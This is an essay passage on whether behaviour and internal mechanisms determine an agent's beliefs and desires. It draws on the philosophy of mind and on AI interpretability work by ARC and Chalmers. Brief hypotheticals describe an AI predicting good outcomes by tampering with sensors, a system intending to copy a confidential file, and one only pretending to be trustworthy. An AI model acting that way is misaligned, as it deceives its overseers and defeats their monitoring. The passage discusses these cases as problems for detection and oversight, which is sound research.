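Elsie seems to belong in Class III too, because driving around ran down its battery, which changed how it responded to light. This makes passing the test weak evidence of agency, but it doesn't contradict the proposal, which is only that agents must be in Class III.

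### Two reasons for the same answer

In all these cases, a better probe or intervention might have told the rival explanations apart. In the post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the AI alignment research group ARC asks whether this is always possible in practice, even with complete access to a system's internal workings. ARC is worried about an AI system that predicts good sensor readings either because things will go well or because someone will tamper with the sensors. The group wants to know whether one can always tell from the system's internal calculations which reason explains a prediction.

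The post's closest example to a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ and dividing $a^n$ by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, then $n$ passes. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, and it passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same output for a prime and for 561, but for different reasons.

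Here, looking inside the calculation helps. With $a = 2$, one can reach $2^{560}$ by starting from $2^{35}$ and squaring four times. Dividing each result by 561 leaves these remainders:

$$263,\quad 166,\quad 67,\quad 1,\quad 1.$$

Squaring 67 and dividing by 561 gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares did that, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test, a better test, is based on this idea.

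But someone who knew only the Fermat test could look at the same five numbers and see nothing unusual about 67. ARC points out that people had the Fermat test for many years before they discovered a reliable way to distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers in the 1970s. An observer with full access to a neural network could likewise see the relevant number without knowing that it matters.

The post's author knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart, but guesses there is only about a 20% chance that a general rule that such mechanisms can be told apart efficiently is both true and strong enough to detect tampering with sensors. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, partly because nobody has yet defined precisely what makes two mechanisms different.

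## The philosophical argument that behaviour underdetermines mind

Philosophers have a general argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what is in an agent's mind. It concerns the agent's beliefs, which are what it takes to be true, and its desires, the philosophers' usual word for motivations:

1. An agent's behaviour follows from its beliefs and desires only jointly.
2. A difference in desires can cancel out a difference in beliefs, so that the behaviour stays the same.
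3. So, whatever an agent does, more than one combination of beliefs and desires fits.
4. So no body of behaviour determines what an agent believes or what it desires.

Block (1981) reports in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used the first premise against behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just tending to behave in certain ways. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will usually take one if you offer it, but not if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease or would rather not owe you a favour. Even describing what someone did can involve a guess about her mind. Block points out that the same motions could be throwing something or dancing to get ants off.

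To assess the second premise, suppose Ana takes an umbrella to work. She may think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or she may think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to rain, $b$ the benefit of having an umbrella if it rains, and $c$ the nuisance of carrying it. She takes the umbrella if $p \times b > c$. If $c$ is 5, then $p = 0.6$ and $b = 10$ explain her behaviour exactly as well as $p = 0.2$ and $b = 30$, since both products are 6. As with the $a \times b$ robot, the behaviour depends on the two values only through their product.

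A bet looks like a good way to find $p$, because winning £10 has nothing to do with staying dry. If Ana thinks rain is likely, she should prefer a bet on rain to a bet on a dry day. But this assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather. Suppose that, if she thinks rain is unlikely, everything that happens on a wet day matters three times as much to her, and everything that happens on a dry day half as much:

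| | Thinks rain is likely | Thinks rain is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benefit of an umbrella in the rain | 10 | 30 |
| Nuisance of carrying it on a wet day | 5 | 15 |
| Nuisance of carrying it on a dry day | 5 | 2.5 |
| Value of £10 on a wet day | 1 | 3 |
| Value of £10 on a dry day | 1 | 0.5 |

The bet on rain is worth $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ under one explanation and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ under the other. The bet on a dry day is worth 0.4 under both, and the average nuisance of the umbrella is still 5. Every other choice is also worth the same under both, as long as Ana can't affect the weather. Showing her a new forecast doesn't help us tell the explanations apart if she would treat it as equally strong evidence under both.

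The observer could learn more about Ana's desires by controlling the weather. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she spends tomorrow in a town where it always rains or one where it never does. Ana picks one of the towns and receives £10 only if the coin sends her there. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she has no reason to prefer either town. If it is worth six times as much to her in the rain, she will pick the rainy one. But she would also pick the rainy town if money were worth the same to her in any weather and she suspected that the coin favoured rain. The observer can therefore infer her desires from her choice only by assuming that she believes the coin is fair.

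### A strong thesis and a weak one

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics at the start of the twentieth century. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs other assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem thought this was a serious problem only for physics, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later applied it more widely.

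Underdetermination can mean that the evidence we have now isn't enough to choose between the explanations (the weak thesis), or that no possible evidence would be (the strong thesis). The encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination* (2009) gives an everyday example of the weak thesis. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, you can't have bought six oranges. You may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and someone could find out what you bought by looking in your bag.

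The first premise of the argument about minds supports only the weak thesis. It shows that an observer who doesn't know Ana's desires can't work out her beliefs from one action, but it leaves open whether more behaviour would help. The strong thesis needs the second premise to hold for everything an agent could do in every possible experiment, and Ana's example proves this only for choices that don't affect the weather. Since evidence can include more than behaviour, the strong thesis also needs a premise the argument lacks, namely that nothing inside the agent would settle what the agent believes and wants.

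The argument also doesn't show that all explanations that fit the behaviour are equally probable. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* distinguishes between evidence that can't prove a theory and evidence that can't even make it probable. If two explanations fit Ana's behaviour, her behaviour proves neither, but one may still be much more likely. The theory that she values money six times as much when it rains is unlikely because most people don't. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, mentions Quine's claim that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may", but being able to hold on to the rain theory doesn't make it reasonable.

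### Interpreting a stranger

Quine also applied this kind of reasoning to language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a man whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses it means "rabbit", and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. He agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so his answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to identify his word for "same", and the word she picked might mean "part of the same animal as".

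Quine went beyond the strong thesis and held that there is no fact about which translation is right, so the translator isn't missing anything. This follows only if meaning consists entirely of what people can observe in a speaker's behaviour, which Quine believed. Someone who thinks meaning also depends on what happens in the speaker's head can accept the rabbit example and still reject his conclusion.

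Donald Davidson, Quine's student, asked how an interpreter could succeed. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that someone who doesn't understand a speaker's words can't know the speaker's beliefs in detail either, and so has to work out both together. If the man says "Gavagai" when there is no rabbit, the word may not mean "rabbit", or he may have mistaken a stone for one. Davidson's remedy is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter treats the speaker as consistent and mostly right. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson thought it made no sense to attribute one belief to someone without attributing many others, so an interpreter can't work one belief at a time.

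In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man, Karl. He asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six principles that limit the answer. One is a more careful version of the principle of charity: Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and roughly the desires our basic values would give us if we had his beliefs. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. A third is that what Karl says should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.

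These principles would help with Ana. An observer who doesn't value money more in the rain, and who knows of nothing in Ana's past that would make her different, should conclude that she thinks rain is likely. If she also says so, that further supports the conclusion.

A sceptic could ask why Ana should resemble the observer at all. Lewis answers that the principles are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", so a state that broke them badly wouldn't count as either. Armstrong and Mindermann, in their argument about planners and rewards, instead treat such principles as assumptions that an observer has to add. The difference matters most for agents unlike us, such as an octopus or a program. Charity may be false of them if it is an assumption about people, but if it is part of the meaning of the words, an agent it doesn't fit may have no beliefs or desires.

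Even if Lewis is right, he hasn't shown that behaviour alone is enough, because his interpreter also knows what is happening inside Karl. In a 1983 postscript, he added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking only about Karl and not others of his kind.

### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued that a mental state might never show in behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They feel pain and dislike it, but mention it only in a calm and pleasant voice. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who have suppressed even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. A super-super-spartan never screams, even though he might be thinking that he will if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

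If this story makes sense, no behaviour follows from pain alone, because what people in pain do also depends on their beliefs and desires. Putnam compares pain to a disease. When doctors discovered the polio virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, because they didn't have the virus. The disease was the cause of the symptoms, and Putnam thinks pain is likewise the cause of wincing, not the wincing.

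A behaviourist could reply that the story is untestable, and so in some sense absurd, because nobody could tell super-super-spartans from people who really felt no pain. Putnam agrees that their behaviour wouldn't distinguish them, but answers that we could examine their brains. He concedes that finding the electrical pattern that goes with pain in us wouldn't be enough, because their brains might work differently. So he imagines that scientists discover waves coming from human brains and learn to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English complaints about pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. He accepts that later evidence could overturn the conclusion that they feel pain, for example if scientists found a second kind of wave in which the super-super-spartans joked about having fooled us.

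Putnam's story therefore supports a strong thesis about behaviour but not about evidence in general. Even the thesis about behaviour depends on his stipulation that nothing makes super-super-spartans show their pain. He describes an ordinary super-spartan who gives up the ideology, starts to wince, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. If an observer could persuade a super-super-spartan to give it up too, behaviour would become informative again, although the observer would have to assume that the convert was sincere.

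### A conversation from a table

Block imagines a machine that behaves intelligently but has no intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It could reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

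He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He allows that Martians who processed information very differently from us could still be intelligent. His example rules out one kind of process but doesn't show that behaviour fails to reveal which beliefs or desires an intelligent agent has.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. But an observer talking to a real agent can rule out a complete table because of its size,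 so the example gives the observer much less reason to doubt that the agent is intelligent.

Another objection is that intelligence means replying sensibly without searching through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Block points out that this adds a condition on what happens inside. He also describes a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It might avoid the exponential growth, but he thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. This conclusion is harder to accept than his claim that the lookup table isn't intelligent, because the computer would reproduce everything that happens in your brain when you think.

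*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block had already considered one possible sign, that a machine with an old table couldn't discuss the latest news. He answered that the programmers could have the machine imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who is intelligent but hasn't heard any news for 25 years.

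### New instruments and background knowledge

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the strong thesis. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), they examined the claims that every successful theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences and that no conceivable evidence could settle which theory to choose.

Against the first claim, they argued that a tie between two theories may not last. New instruments let people observe things they couldn't before. Theories also make predictions only with the help of background assumptions, so their predictions can change as background knowledge changes. The bulb on the $a \times b$ robot is a new instrument, and proof that Ana trusts the coin would be new background knowledge.

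They argued against the second that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. Neither explanation of Ana's behaviour predicts how other people value money on wet days. But if a study found that hardly anyone valued money six times as much in the rain, that would count against the explanation in which Ana does.

Potter (1996), in *Underdetermination undeterred*, replied that their attack misses the fundamental version of the thesis and doesn't defeat even the version they considered. They showed that we can't assume every theory has a rival that evidence can't distinguish from it, but people have constructed such rivals in particular cases, as with shaped rewards. Those rivals are equivalent on a stated kind of evidence, such as an agent's choices in one environment, and another kind may distinguish them. No measurement can decide between descriptions that agree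 about the mechanism as well as the behaviour, like the two descriptions of a light-seeking vehicle with filters in its wires.

### Whether there is a further fact

Daniel Dennett's approach suggests that such ties needn't be a problem. He uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe his view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully. If the two explanations of Ana predicted everything she does equally well, there might be no further fact about which was true.

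Realists reply that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, so the further fact lies in the agent's internal organisation. Something in Ana's brain might track how likely rain is and affect both what she carries and what she says. If someone could measure or alter it, the two explanations would make different predictions. The reply is convincing if such a part exists. But realists also have to say which internal differences matter, because very different neural circuits can produce the same rhythm, and few people would say that two lobsters want different things just because their synapses differ.

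In a 2025 paper, Rajcic and Søgaard draw a more radical conclusion from Dennett's view, which is that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticise a method that scores an agent by how well its decisions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a particular goal. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is as good as any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They also ask how to tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this piece of cheese, or wants it now, or wants to stop anyone else from eating it.

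An experimenter can deal with many of these cases one at a time. Putting cheese in the maze separates the wanderer from the seeker, and swapping the piece for another shows whether the mouse wanted that one in particular. But one can always describe the goal in more detail, so no finite series of tests will settle every version. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the agent. The score can still be objective in one sense, since two observers who used the same model and records would get the same result. But the choice of model, including which goals to consider, depends on the observer.

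### A log of a machine's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", a programme that would describe AI systems by what they believe and want as well as by their mechanisms. One of its aims is thought logging, which would turn a system's internal processes into a running list of its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. Such a log might show that a system believes a file is confidential and intends to copy it.

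*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises Quine's and Davidson's problem as an objection to logging an AI system's attitudes. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and its contents would depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find constraints strict enough to pick out one set or give up the idea that interpretation determines attitudes.

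This objection is more serious than Quine's point about rabbits, because Chalmers's method would use the system's internal processes as well as its behaviour. But it shows only that several logs may fit, and doesn't give an example of two that do for a real system. How much the ambiguity matters also depends on where the logs disagree. If every acceptable log of a system includes a plan to copy the file, its operators can act on that. But they can't learn whether the system is trustworthy, which is what they most want to know, if some acceptable logs describe it as trustworthy and others as only pretending to be.

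### Understanding through interaction

Most of these arguments involve an observer who infers what is in someone else's mind. Jung (2026) argues in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* that this model is wrong for most social life and that robot designers rely on it too much. He identifies three assumptions behind it: that meaning starts in a hidden mental state and travels outwards, that understanding requires inference, and that behaviour and its context already contain everything a passive observer needs.

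Jung thinks that people usually create the meaning of an action together as they respond to each other. If someone raises a hand in a corridor, the movement could become a greeting, depending on what happens next. A robot should therefore treat its own actions as ways of finding out what is going on. It might wave back, see how the person reacts, and correct itself if the person looks puzzled. Jung wants roboticists to stop treating the inference of mental states as the foundation of all social behaviour, but not to abandon it.

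Jung's criticism of passive observation fits the earlier experiments, in which observers learned more by intervening. So does his example of a self-driving car that changes lanes, since the car can learn about the other drivers from how they respond to its movements. Jung also cites language models as evidence that social interaction doesn't require inferring mental states, because they only predict what is likely to come next. This evidence is weaker, since a language model that nobody programmed to infer what people want may still learn to do so because that improves its predictions.

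Interaction doesn't refute the argument about beliefs and desires, because responses are also behaviour, and more than one combination of beliefs and desires may explain them. Often this doesn't matter, since two people can greet each other successfully whether they are friendly or only being polite. It matters when someone has to decide whether to trust the other person, because a swindler can keep a conversation going as smoothly as a friend.
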